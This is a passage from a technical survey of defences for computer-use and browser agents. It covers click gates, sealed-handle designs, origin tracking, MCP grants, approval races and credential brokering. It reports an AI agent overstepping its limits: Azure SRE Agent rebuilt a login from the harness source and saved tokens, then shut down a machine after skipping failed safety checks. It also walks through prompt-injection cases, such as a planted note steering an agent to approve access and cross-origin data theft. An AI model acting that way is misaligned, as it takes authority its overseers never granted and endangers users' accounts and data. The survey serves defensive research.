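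The text check matters more for buttons that look the same whether their use is harmful or not. In 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image check scored 0 and the text check scored 1.0. However, the agent's stated reason revealed the harm in these scenarios. In one case it was sending stolen API keys, and in another the weekly status. The perfect score therefore applies to agents that state their harmful purpose. An agent deceived by an injected email may well believe it is helping the user and give a harmless reason.

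The gate also checks each click alone, so it misses harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. It doesn't inspect typed text, such as the body of an email or a command in a terminal. Its reference sets have to come from the setting where the agent works. When Liu and colleagues tried texts from a different domain, the text check rejected every harmless instruction. In the sales office, an agent that says it is "sending the requested file" and clicks an ordinary "Send" button would probably pass both checks, because neither covers the recipient.

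### Fixing the action before reading untrusted content

Liu and colleagues' gate inspects a click after the model has chosen it. Another approach is to restrict what can influence the choice. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents that call tools, to computer use. A planning model that never sees the screen writes a complete program for the task, with branches for the situations that might arise. While the program runs, a second model looks at the screen and reports details the program needs, such as where a button is or whether a cookie notice is visible. Text on the screen can affect these reports but can't add actions to the program.

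Planning without seeing the screen requires long programs and reduces performance. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for tasks with ordinary tools. On OSWorld, the design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, when a task counted as solved if any of five plans worked. With a single plan, it kept 28 percent.

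The second model remains a weak point. If something on the screen misleads it, the program can take the wrong branch or click in the wrong place while still following the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the model's answers against the page's structure and against another model, but misleading content got past both checks. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack can work without changing the branch. In 4 of 5 runs, misleading content made the CaMeL-based agent click a different control from the one its plan specified.

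*Secure-CUA* therefore separates two requirements. Generation integrity means that untrusted content can influence the choice of action only in ways fixed beforehand. Grounding integrity means that the click lands on the object that the action specifies. The first requirement can be written as

*a* = *f*(*T*, *e*(*U*))

where *a* is the action, *T* the trusted part of the screen and *U* the untrusted part. The function *e* extracts permitted values from *U*, and *f* builds the action from them. The system fixes both functions before it reads *U*.

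Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, and the review contains an instruction to use the Title field instead. The system proceeds as follows:

1. A browser extension covers untrusted regions, including the review, with labelled placeholders.
2. A model reads the masked page and writes a short program for the next action only. The program states what to ask about the hidden review, what type of answer to expect and where the answer may go.
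3. An isolated model reads the review and answers. The program can use numbers and yes-or-no answers to choose between branches, but it handles free text as a sealed reference that it can pass on and not read.
4. Another model finds the Description field on the masked page, without receiving the review.
5. The runtime, which carries out the actions, checks that the element at that point is permitted and accepts text. Only then does it insert the review.

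The review's instruction ends up as text in the Description field, and the Title doesn't change. Because the system writes a new program at each step, it can adapt to what has appeared on the page more easily than a plan written in advance can.

Choudhary and colleagues measured the defense's effect on performance using 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, with three models and five runs per task. *Secure-CUA* completed 53.55 percent of tasks, against 55.12 percent for an undefended agent and 13.17 percent for the CaMeL-based one. It took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Some models' results changed more on individual sites than the average suggests. With the defense, Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 20.4 percentage points on one site, while Claude Opus 5 lost up to 13.4 on another. The comparison with CaMeL may be somewhat unfair, because the CaMeL-based agent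 always used the older GPT-5 as its planner, and Foerster and colleagues had found that results depend mainly on the planner.

None of these runs included attacks. The argument for security relies on a proof, which assumes that the system labels everything an attacker controls as untrusted and that no action bypasses the runtime. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand. If a rule wrongly marked the subject line of a stranger's email as trusted, the model that writes the program would read that subject line. The design limits how the program uses the isolated model's answers, but those answers can still be wrong.

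*Secure-CUA* protects the user's instruction from a stranger's text, but it doesn't decide whether the instruction is allowed. If an employee asks the agent to mail the customer list to an outside partner, the system will do it unless a separate policy forbids it. Such a policy would be easier to apply because each program specifies an operation, a description of the target and the data to insert, and the runtime can check these before anything happens on the screen. So far the implementation works only on web pages, where the extension can label each element. A desktop mail window would need another way to separate trusted from untrusted content.

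## Checking what the agent does in a browser

A gate gets more information from a web page than from most desktop windows. The page's structure identifies buttons, fields and links, and its address shows which site it belongs to. But a page runs its own code, which determines what a click does, and the browser is often logged in to the user's accounts.

### The authority of a logged-in session

When an employee signs in to webmail, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests. The site treats any request with that cookie as the employee's. According to *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), the session also authenticates an agent's requests as the user's at every site where the user is signed in. An agent that only needs to read one message can therefore also send mail, delete folders or change settings. Some products rely on this. Sood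 (2026) reports in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that, with permission, Google's agent can use saved credentials and the accounts a user is signed in to, though sensitive actions need approval.

In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve*, the user asks only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A note planted on the page claims the work is blocked until someone clears an "access review", and a link leads to a consent page on another site. If the agent approves the request there, it grants access the user never asked for. The second site receives a valid approval from a logged-in user, so it would normally accept it.

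OpenAI advises developers to give the agent a list of permitted sites and a fresh browser profile, which starts without any logged-in sessions. This protects the employee's other accounts, but the sales agent still has to log in to webmail, where it has the employee's full authority.

### Why the same-origin policy does not restrain an agent

Browsers already separate sites through the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one origin from reading a page from another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port. The policy doesn't stop a person from copying text between sites, because the person has chosen to do so.

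An agent can move data automatically without using a script. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that text from one page stays in the agent's interaction history, and the agent can later type it into a page from another origin without triggering the browser's check. This can happen by accident, for example when an agent summarises a page that embeds content from another site and writes the summary into a text box. It can also happen through prompt injection, where the injected text works much like a script that can use everything the agent has read.

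Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They demonstrated cross-origin data theft in ChatGPT Atlas, and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for it if a prompt injection succeeded. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox separated sites better but gave their agents fewer abilities. The vendors may have changed their products since the tests.

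### Four places for a gate

An operator can put a gate in the automation driver that controls the browser, in an extension, in the browser itself or in a network proxy.

| Place | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation driver | The agent's commands, the page's text and the element's label | A command, before the browser carries it out | Requests that page scripts or background workers send on their own, unless it also intercepts network traffic |
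| Extension | Web requests and the contents of pages | A single web request | Messages inside an open WebSocket connection, and other browsers |
| Browser itself | The agent's actions, the pages and their origins | An action, a page load or the passing of content to the model | Other browsers and programs |
| Network proxy | The destination, and the full request if the proxy can decrypt it | A connection or request from any program that uses the proxy | The button, the page around it and anything that stays on the machine |

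The driver is the easiest place for a developer to start. Playwright, a widely used automation library, sends commands such as "click this element" to a browser. In OpenAI's visitor-badge example, the gate in a Playwright driver lets the agent type only "Mira", only into the name field, and click only the "Create badge" button. The same program blocks all the page's network requests. A real site needs some of those requests, so the developer has to decide which to allow.

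Many drivers use the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which was made for debugging, or WebDriver BiDi, which W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026) defines as a mechanism for controlling browsers remotely. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, implements BiDi by translating its commands into CDP. A gate that checks only BiDi commands would therefore miss commands another program sends directly over CDP.

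BiDi was designed for software testing and assumes complete trust between the controlling program and the browser. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reports that Google engineers have proposed "restricted sessions" for agents, though the proposal is at an early stage. An agent would start with only default permissions and have to request more. An access list would specify which origins it may visit, which commands it may send and which events it may receive. The user could pause the session or revoke permissions.

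*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the other three places to put a gate. A gate built into the browser gives the strongest guarantee that every request passes through it, but it requires the vendor's cooperation or a modified browser. An extension is easy to install, but it works reliably only if no other extension or privileged component interferes with its requests. A proxy can block traffic regardless of what happens in the browser, but its rules are usually coarse and may also affect programs unrelated to the agent.

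### One click and the requests it causes

On the webmail route, the agent tells the driver to click the element labelled "Send". The site's script then collects the message and sends a request to the mail server. A gate in the driver can read the button's label and perhaps the recipient's address on the page, but it can't determine for certain what the click will do. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect depends on the page's scripts and the site's server. Google's proposed access list has the same problem. According to Europa Press, once the list permits clicks on a page, it can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes information.

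A proxy that can decrypt a request can inspect the data going to the server, but it can't determine which button triggered the request or whether anyone clicked at all. Webmail sites often save drafts automatically and upload an attachment as soon as the user adds it, so the customer list may be on the mail server before the agent clicks "Send". The final request may contain only a reference to the file, in which case a proxy searching it for customers' names would find none.

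Neither gate can detect the user's purpose, so neither can distinguish a message the employee asked for from one prompted by a stranger's email. A gate can combine the label, the request and the user's original instruction, but it has to get each from a different source.

Sites could make checking easier by describing their operations to agents. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) describes a proposed standard, on trial in Chrome 149, that lets a site offer its functions and forms as tools. A mail site could offer a "send" tool with fields for the recipient and attachment, and a gate could check those fields, though the ordinary "Send" button would still need its own gate.

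### Policies on web requests

ceLLMate, a browser extension, works on requests because clicks that change something on a site normally lead to a request to its server. In an early experiment, Meng and colleagues prohibited an agent from navigating directly to a site. The agent found the site through a search engine and clicked the result. A rule on the request applies however the agent gets there.

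To know what a request means, ceLLMate uses an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests to named operations. For Amazon, a request to the address that submits an order becomes "PlaceOrder". The site's developers or another trusted party write the sitemap, along with a set of policies that allow an operation, deny it or allow it under a condition. The system then works as follows:

1. The user gives a task, such as buying a coffee maker on Amazon for no more than 50 dollars.
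2. A language model chooses the sites and policies that the task needs. It receives the user's instruction and the policy descriptions but no web content, so a malicious page can't influence its choice.
3. The user reviews the policies and their limits, and the extension fixes them for the session.
4. The extension looks up every request in a table and allows it, blocks it or runs a small function to check the condition.

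A spending limit can be hard to enforce. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total price, which appears only on the checkout page, and the browser discards that page before sending the request. The extension therefore stores the last total it read. That total may be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and checks out immediately, so a small program between the agent and the browser slows down rapid instructions. A 50-dollar limit would also allow two 49-dollar orders, so ceLLMate can count requests to restrict the agent to one order.

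Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate with 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The attacks included deleting a project and stealing access tokens. Scripts carried them out directly, as if the attacker had full control of the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12, which is good evidence that its enforcement works even when the model fails. However, the permitted tasks involved only reading and writing GitLab issues, and every attack needed an operation outside that permission. If a policy allows comments, ceLLMate doesn't check their content, and it doesn't track whether a stranger's text led to a permitted request.

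The choice of policies is less certain. Three models from 2025 chose the correct set of policies in at least 94 percent of tasks in each category of site. Of 32 shopping tasks that also required a limit or other value, the models got 26 to 31 entirely right. Newer models would probably do better, and the user can correct mistakes before the session starts.

ceLLMate adds modest overhead. A test of 11 page-navigation steps took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. The extension used about 25 megabytes of memory. Writing and maintaining the sitemaps is probably the larger burden. The researchers wrote one for 51 GitLab operations by hand, and if a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the browser has only the protection it had before. That is weaker than the fail-safe defaults Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. ceLLMate also doesn't interpret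 WebSocket messages, which some sites use for live updates.

Permission to send mail would be too broad for the sales office, so the company would need a condition on the recipient and the attachment. If the final request contains only a reference to the attachment, the gate would also have to record which file the agent uploaded earlier. A simpler policy would allow the agent to send attachments only to colleagues.

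### Following data from site to site

Other designs track where data came from. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which labels data with its origin when the agent reads it and passes the label on to any text the agent produces from it. If the agent tries to write that text into a page from another origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In the researchers' own benchmark, it reduced violations to zero and increased running time by 2.07 to 5.79 percent.

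Zverev and colleagues argue that enforcing the same-origin policy on agents is neither sufficient nor necessary. An agent can leak a private message by posting it in a public comment on the same site, and many ordinary tasks require copying data between sites. In the sales office, SOPGuard would ask for approval whenever the agent copied an order number from another site into webmail.

Their system, SPIDES, labels individual page elements. Each label has an integrity value *I*, either trusted or untrusted, and a set *R* of readers who may receive the content. The harness keeps a similar label, *I*₀ and *R*₀, for everything the model has seen so far. It hides an element behind a placeholder if

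(*I*₀ = trusted and *I* = untrusted) or *R*₀ ⊈ *R*

SPIDES uses a placeholder to hide any content that would make the model's context less trustworthy or reduce the number of parties who may receive the model's output. As in *Secure-CUA*, the agent can still pass the placeholder on or have an isolated model process the hidden content. SPIDES asks the user to approve any click or form submission on a trusted site if untrusted data has influenced that action. It also asks before any action that would send data to a site that isn't allowed to receive it.

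The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever untrusted content has reached the model. SPIDES blocked every attack, while 53.2 to 73.2 percent succeeded against SOPGuard. The new tests included attacks within a single origin, which SOPGuard does not try to stop, so they don't contradict its earlier result. SPIDES completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

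SPIDES depends on site operators to label their pages correctly. Its reader sets contain websites, not mail recipients, so SPIDES could keep the customer list off a stranger's website, but if webmail is a permitted reader, it can't distinguish a colleague's address from an outsider's. It would still stop a message that a stranger's text had caused, but perhaps not one the agent sent to the wrong person by mistake.

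### Google's controls in Chrome

Google can build its enforcement point into the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several controls, of which the limits on origins are closest to a traditional access rule. For each task, a component that receives no untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant and marks each as read-only or read-writable. The agent may click and type only on the read-writable ones. Chrome can keep content from all other origins, such as an advertisement in a frame, from reaching the model. Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable origins. Chrome also restricts web addresses that the model generates to known public ones, because an address can contain private data.

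A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so content on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the agent has to plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user. A classifier also checks every page the agent reads for prompt injections.

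The user has to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model never receives the password. The agent also "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. The rule for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, but recognising a consequential action depends partly on a model.

Google launched its browsing agent, auto browse, in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). By August, Berschadski was describing additional controls for companies in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026). Chrome's paid enterprise version applies data-loss prevention rules to agents as well as employees, and an agent can't open or export data that the employee isn't authorised to access. Chrome's history also marks pages that the agent opened in the background.

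In the sales office, the origin limits alone would not protect the customer list, because the agent needs to read the customer database and write in webmail. The company would have to rely on the critic, the confirmation or a data-loss rule. Berschadski's example of an action that requires approval is a mass email, while Parker mentions sending messages in general, so a company should test whether a single email with an attachment triggers the confirmation. Neither reports how often the critic or the confirmations fail. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for breaching these boundaries, which is some evidence that it has confidence in them but doesn't show how often they fail.

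### When the page changes before the click

A gate that approves a click still faces the delay between looking and acting. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the problem in terms of what an action refers to. Let *s*ᶜ be the state of the page when the agent observes it and *s*ᵘ its state when the action takes place. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

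*s*ᶜ ≠ *s*ᵘ and Bind(*a*, *s*ᶜ) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*ᵘ)

One study tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Some pages moved or covered a button. Others changed a value, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy below $600. On the rest, a login code or puzzle expired. The seven agents that clicked at coordinates failed when the layout changed, but the three that selected page elements directly did not. All ten failed when a value changed or a step expired, because finding the right button doesn't help if the price beside it has changed.

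The researchers' defence uses two functions that browsers already provide. One records changes to the page's structure, text and important attributes, and the other records changes in the size of elements. Both start recording when the agent observes the page. Just before the agent acts, the harness checks the records. If it finds any change, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added this defence to one of OpenAI's sample agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without it, every case triggered the vulnerability at least once, and a warning in the model's instructions made no measurable difference. The defence prevented this in every run. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between checking and acting, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning.

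These cases all contained a change that mattered, so they don't measure how often the defence would stop harmless work. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that constantly changing advertisements and live widgets can cause unnecessary pauses. The defence can also miss changes, because it doesn't look inside frames from other origins and a script can change what a button does without altering the page's structure or size. It would therefore catch some but not all of the invisible changes that Xu's screenshot comparison missed.

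No browser currently lets an outside program check a page and act on it in one indivisible step. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could briefly freeze a small part of the page, or accept a click with a condition attached and carry it out only if the condition still holds. Systems such as ceLLMate avoid part of the problem by checking the requests the page sends. They can stop a misdirected click from causing a forbidden operation, but not from causing a permitted operation on the wrong item.

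### Actions outside the gated browser

Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can only click, type and navigate within web pages, and can't change browser settings, open local files or use developer tools. An agent with screen control may be able to do all of these things. It could switch off the extension in the browser's settings unless an administrator has locked the extension on, which Chrome's enterprise policies allow. It could also open a second browser that has its own sessions and no gate.

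A shell command can contact a web server without a browser. Of the four places, only the proxy could receive that request, and only if the network offers no way around it, as in the confined environment that *Kairos* describes. Even then, the proxy would have no page or button to help it interpret the request. A desktop mail program may also use a mail protocol that a web proxy doesn't understand.

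Files create a similar gap. Suppose the agent downloads the customer list from a company website and later attaches it to an email in the desktop mail program. SOPGuard and SPIDES label data inside the agent's browsing session, but an ordinary file on disk doesn't keep those labels. The mail program would handle the list like any other attachment, even if the browser gate had recorded where it came from.

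## Checking calls to application APIs and tool servers

When the sales agent sends mail through the mail service's API, the call has separate fields for the operation, the recipient and the attachment. This channel is the easiest of the four to read because a gate doesn't have to interpret pixels or page elements. Making sure that every call reaches the gate is harder, because a script can often contact the same service directly.

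### The path of a call

A call to a mail tool normally takes five steps:

1. The model outputs the name of a tool, such as "send message", with its arguments.
2. The harness's dispatcher, the code that matches tool names to programs, checks the format of the arguments and runs the tool. If the tool is on a tool server, the dispatcher sends that server an MCP request.
3. A gateway, if the company has installed one, receives the requests for all its tool servers and forwards them.
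4. The tool server converts the call into a request to the mail service and attaches a credential, such as a token, which tells the service whose account is asking.
5. The mail service checks the credential and sends the message.

A gate can sit in the dispatcher, the gateway or the service. The dispatcher has the most context, including the conversation, and handles the harness's built-in tools. But a script the agent starts can bypass it by calling the API directly. A gateway can run on another machine, where the agent can't alter it, and can apply the same rules to every agent in the company. But it receives no calls from built-in tools or from programs that contact the mail service directly. A gate in the mail service covers requests from all of these, as well as from webmail and the desktop mail window. However, a request usually identifies only the account that sent it, not the program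 or instruction that caused it, and the company may be unable to change the service's code.

### What the fields reveal

With structured fields, the company can write its rule as a simple comparison: if the attachment is the customer list, the recipient's address must belong to the company. The gate can also refuse any operation or field it doesn't recognise.

The fields in a call can still misrepresent what the tool will do. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, built a gate for MCP-style tools and removed its checks one at a time. When the caller's description of a resource could override the resource the tool would actually open, an unauthorised read succeeded. A gate therefore has to resolve names the same way the tool does. Some tools are also too general for their fields to help much, such as a shell tool with a single text field that can hold an entire program.

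### Hiding a tool and refusing its use

An operator can leave the mail tool off the list of tools that the harness gives the model. The model is then less likely to call that tool, but the list doesn't control what the dispatcher will run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Llama 3.3 70B invented tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs. If an invented name matches a hidden tool, the dispatcher may run that tool. A script or another agent may also call the tool server without receiving the list.

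Authorisation is a separate check made when the call arrives. In Liu's tests, removing the filter on the tool list exposed protected entries in two cases, while removing the authorisation check let six more attacks succeed. Liu doesn't count a public tool list as a vulnerability in itself.

To authorise a call, the gate also has to know who is making it. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a request may include the client's name, but nothing authenticates that name, so the gate has to get the caller's identity from somewhere else, such as an authenticated connection.

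### Grants for individual calls

A grant records which caller may use which operation on which resource. Liu compared five controllers on 18 scripted violations and 25 legitimate workflows.

| Controller | Violations that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only, with no authorisation | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Ownership checks and approval prompts, with every prompt approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
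| The same checks, with high-risk prompts declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| Access-control list, split between a gateway and the service | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| HCP, which makes the same checks in one central runtime | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

Liu designed the cases around the properties that the last two controllers enforce, so the zeros are unsurprising. The comparison is more useful as evidence that a gate can be central or split without changing its decisions, and that approval prompts are a poor substitute for grants.

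Liu also tested live models on AgentDojo tasks. The injected text reached gpt-6.1-sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal. With deepseek-v4-pro and no gate, four attacks succeeded, including one that transferred money to the attacker. The two grant-based controllers refused all ten attack calls that deepseek-v4-pro made under them.

In a follow-up, three other models never attempted the attacker's goal in 209 trials with a clear result. Without a gate, however, the agents made 57 write calls outside their grants. The access-control list refused 98 such calls and HCP refused 93. Most calls that such a gate refuses may therefore be the agent's own departures from the task. Some could be harmless, since Liu derived the grants from a single reference solution for each task. On tasks without injections, agents completed 68 of 69 sessions with no gate, 60 of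 68 with the access-control list and 59 of 67 with HCP.

Liu's tests on real MCP servers showed a larger weakness in per-call grants. They stopped a write to a file outside the grant, but they let a secret through to a permitted file or web address when it was ordinary text in an argument. A stricter policy that refused all external sends after a sensitive read stopped the leak but also blocked an unrelated note. A third design returned the sensitive content as a handle, a sealed reference like those in *Secure-CUA*. This stopped the leak and let the note through, but it failed if the agent already had the secret. None of the three designs worked when the secret's label was missing or wrong.

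In the sales office, handles could keep the customer list out of outgoing messages if the agent only needs to pass it on without reading it. An agent that has to read the list for the weekly report could still type its contents into an email.

### Deciding refusals first

Besides written rules, a call may be subject to a mode (a setting for how much the agent may do without asking), hooks (programs the user adds to run before or after a call), an automatic checker and the user's approval. These can conflict. For example, an employee may have clicked "always allow" for the mail tool before the company banned attachments to outsiders. If the harness looks up the saved permission first and stops there, it will let the agent send an outsider an attachment despite the ban.

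*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions, proposes that the harness must decide firm refusals, such as those from deny rules and protected paths, before it consults the mode, any hook, the checker or the user. It also proposes that no later layer may overturn a refusal. The harness therefore never asks an employee to approve something that the company forbids.

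Joshi suggests testing every combination of rule, mode, hook answer and checker warning to confirm that the strictest refusal always takes precedence. This seems worth doing because the first part of the rule fails in Joshi's harness, although the second part passed its tests. Approval should likewise be an additional condition, as in Liu's grant-based controllers, where it can't replace a missing grant.

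### Calls that run while the user decides

A dispatcher that checks everything in the right order can still run a call too early, because models can request several calls in one turn and many frameworks run them in parallel. *Stop Means Stop* tested six open-source frameworks, five of which offer approval before execution: LangGraph in Python and JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, an approval request paused only its own branch. Another action in the same step took effect while the user was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to stop it. CrewAI, the sixth, asks for feedback only after the tool has run.

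The early effects came from the step that contained the approval request. In 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects that ran alongside the request in that step happened during the pause, and none of the 694 effects scheduled for later did. LangGraph also repeated effects after an approval, because it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. In all six frameworks, some effects happened after the caller had cancelled the run.

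Live models triggered the early effect in 215 of 1,200 LangGraph runs, on three tasks chosen as likely to cause it. The counts ranged from none of 300 for DeepSeek to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o. On an independent customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude mostly made their changes one at a time, so the failure is probably uncommon in their ordinary use. But when a task required two independent actions, such as publishing software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, and the frameworks don't prevent them from combining calls.

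The paper's remedy, SoundGate, runs outside the framework. Every tool asks it for permission just before acting. SoundGate identifies an effect by the run it belongs to and a key, such as "refund" with an order number, and enforces four properties:

- It holds an effect that needs approval until someone decides.
- It keeps refusing a rejected effect, even if the agent submits it again.
- It releases each effect at most once.
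- It refuses all further effects from a run that someone has cancelled.

In all 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no effect happened early. In 20 customer-service episodes, it released all 20 legitimate changes, adding about a millisecond to each. If the gate is unreachable, the tool must not act.

SoundGate controls when an effect may happen but does not assess whether it should. The tool's wrapper declares which effects need approval, and the gate releases the others immediately unless they are repeats or belong to a cancelled run. The company would therefore still need a rule requiring approval for mail with the customer list attached. The keys also have to stay the same across attempts, because SoundGate can't recognise a repeat if the harness creates a new key each time.

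### Making the gate the only destination

SoundGate's wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it. Two Linux features make any tool the developer misses fail visibly instead of acting unchecked.

A network namespace gives a group of processes its own private network. *Stop Means Stop* puts the tool and the gate in a namespace with no outside connection, so any attempt to reach another machine fails. The second method uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, to inspect each attempt to connect or send data and permit only those to the gate's address. With either method, a tool that lacks the wrapper produces an error the first time it tries to use the network. All five Python frameworks passed their repair tests inside a namespace with no outside connection. Neither method covers shared folders or shared memory, so the paper adds system-call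 filtering for those.

A tool confined in this way can't contact the mail service either, so the gate or a program beside it has to send the approved message. Whichever one sends it needs the mail credential, which the agent no longer needs.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

This arrangement is called credential brokering. The agent has no credential that the service would accept, and a broker outside its environment supplies one for each approved request:

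1. The agent requests an operation, with a placeholder or no credential at all.
2. The broker checks the operation, its target and its arguments.
3. If they pass, the broker obtains a short-lived credential, as narrow as the service allows.
4. The broker sends the request with that credential, or adds the credential as the request leaves the agent's environment.
5. The service accepts requests from the broker and rejects every other identity.

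The last step blocks calls by routes that the gate's author did not foresee. If the agent writes its own script for the mail API, or someone installs an unregistered tool server, the call bypasses the gate. The mail service still refuses it because it lacks a valid credential. The operator therefore needs only a list of the identities that the service accepts. The service already keeps this list, which is much shorter than a list of every way to call it.

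*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this method to changes in cloud systems. In its example, an agent wants to open port 443 in a firewall to one internal network. An admission service reviews the proposal and signs a certificate for that exact change. When the agent asks to carry it out, the broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate is still valid and unused, and that the firewall hasn't changed too much since the review. The broker then obtains an Amazon Web Services (AWS) credential for that operation on that firewall group. If AWS can't restrict the credential to one port, a proxy compares the port in the request with the certificate. If nothing can enforce a condition, the broker refuses the request.

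The cloud service has to be configured to match. On AWS, organisation-wide rules reject high-risk changes from any session without the broker's tags. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers, the agents' accounts can observe the system and propose changes but can't change protected resources.

He and Yu prove that an agent can't change a production system without a valid certificate. The proof assumes that the agent has no credentials of its own and that the service rejects everyone except the broker. Nothing else in the proof rules out calls that bypass the broker, so protection against unforeseen routes depends on how the operator has configured the service. In their tests, the broker and its proxy stopped all the bad requests in nine scenarios of 1,000 cases each, but no scenario sent a request straight to the cloud service under another identity, so an operator should test that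 directly.

The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 137 on AWS, which is little compared with the time a model takes to respond. A revocation took up to 5.2 seconds to take effect. The broker carries out whatever the admission service has certified, including bad decisions. If the broker goes down, the agents can't make any changes.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) explains why the company moved credentials out of reach of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. During an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for later use. The harness was supposed to control which credentials the agent received, but the agent bypassed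 it while trying to finish its task, even though nobody had attacked the agent.

Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a small virtual machine. Programs in it, such as git, request credentials in the usual way but receive a handle that is useless outside the machine. A proxy at the boundary exchanges the handle for a real credential only once, and only for the tool call, destination and operation the handle is tied to. A list of permitted destinations would not stop a thief from using a stolen GitHub token at GitHub, because the agent has to be able to reach GitHub.

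Microsoft's *Security overview* for the product is less clear about this. It says in one place that an identity service issues a token to the tool's process, and in another that the proxy attaches the token and the tool's code never handles it. If the first description is literally true, code in that process might be able to read the token during the call.

The agent serves people with different permissions, so the requester's role determines which tools and tool servers exist in the environment and which credentials the proxy may add. Tools the role doesn't allow are absent rather than hidden, because a hidden tool can still run. This addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem, since a user with few rights can't use the agent's greater authority.

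Brokering doesn't prevent a wrong action that the agent is authorized to take. In another incident, the agent had to pass five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. When the logging service failed after the third, the agent relied on its memory of an earlier case and shut the machine down anyway. Microsoft currently blocks deletions and requires a person to approve every change while it develops a guard that would let low-risk changes proceed. It also reports recently closing two gaps. The agent could reach an action blocked in one tool through another execution channel, and an MCP server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had accepted it, without the protocol detecting the change. Microsoft gives no failure rates, so its account is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how well the new design works.

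A broker for the mail API would leave the sales agent at least two other ways to send mail. The browser has a session cookie for webmail, and the desktop mail program has a saved login. The mail service accepts both because the employee needs them. The company could run the agent in an environment that has neither, or give it a separate mail account that works only through the broker. Even then, the agent could upload the list to a stranger's server, which requires no company credential. Azure SRE Agent once sent a test image to a free text-recognition site because it had no tool for reading pictures. Microsoft responded by blocking outgoing connections by default.

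## Checking operating-system calls

An agent can get around credential brokering by uploading the list to a stranger's server, but the upload needs a network connection, which a program can open only through an operating-system call. A gate on these calls can therefore block actions that bypass every gate on tools and web pages.

### What a system call is

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the disk, the network card and the running programs. The processor prevents ordinary programs from using this hardware directly, so a program that wants to read a file has to make a system call. It supplies the operation's number and arguments and transfers control to the kernel, which checks permissions, performs the operation and returns a result.

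To upload the customer list, a script must make operating-system calls to open the file, read it, create a network socket (the endpoint of a connection), connect to the server and send the data. It must make them whether the agent typed a command, wrote the script or used a tool with hidden code.

The kernel has to check each operating-system call itself or pause the call while another program decides. A gate would be easy to add in the standard library through which programs usually make these calls, but Jain and Sekar's *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* rejects this for security purposes, because a program can skip the library and call the kernel directly. File access has to be checked when the program opens the file, because the program can then map the file into its memory and read it without further calls.

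### What each control can decide on

Operating systems offer several controls of this kind, and they differ in what they can base a decision on.

| Control | What it can decide on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
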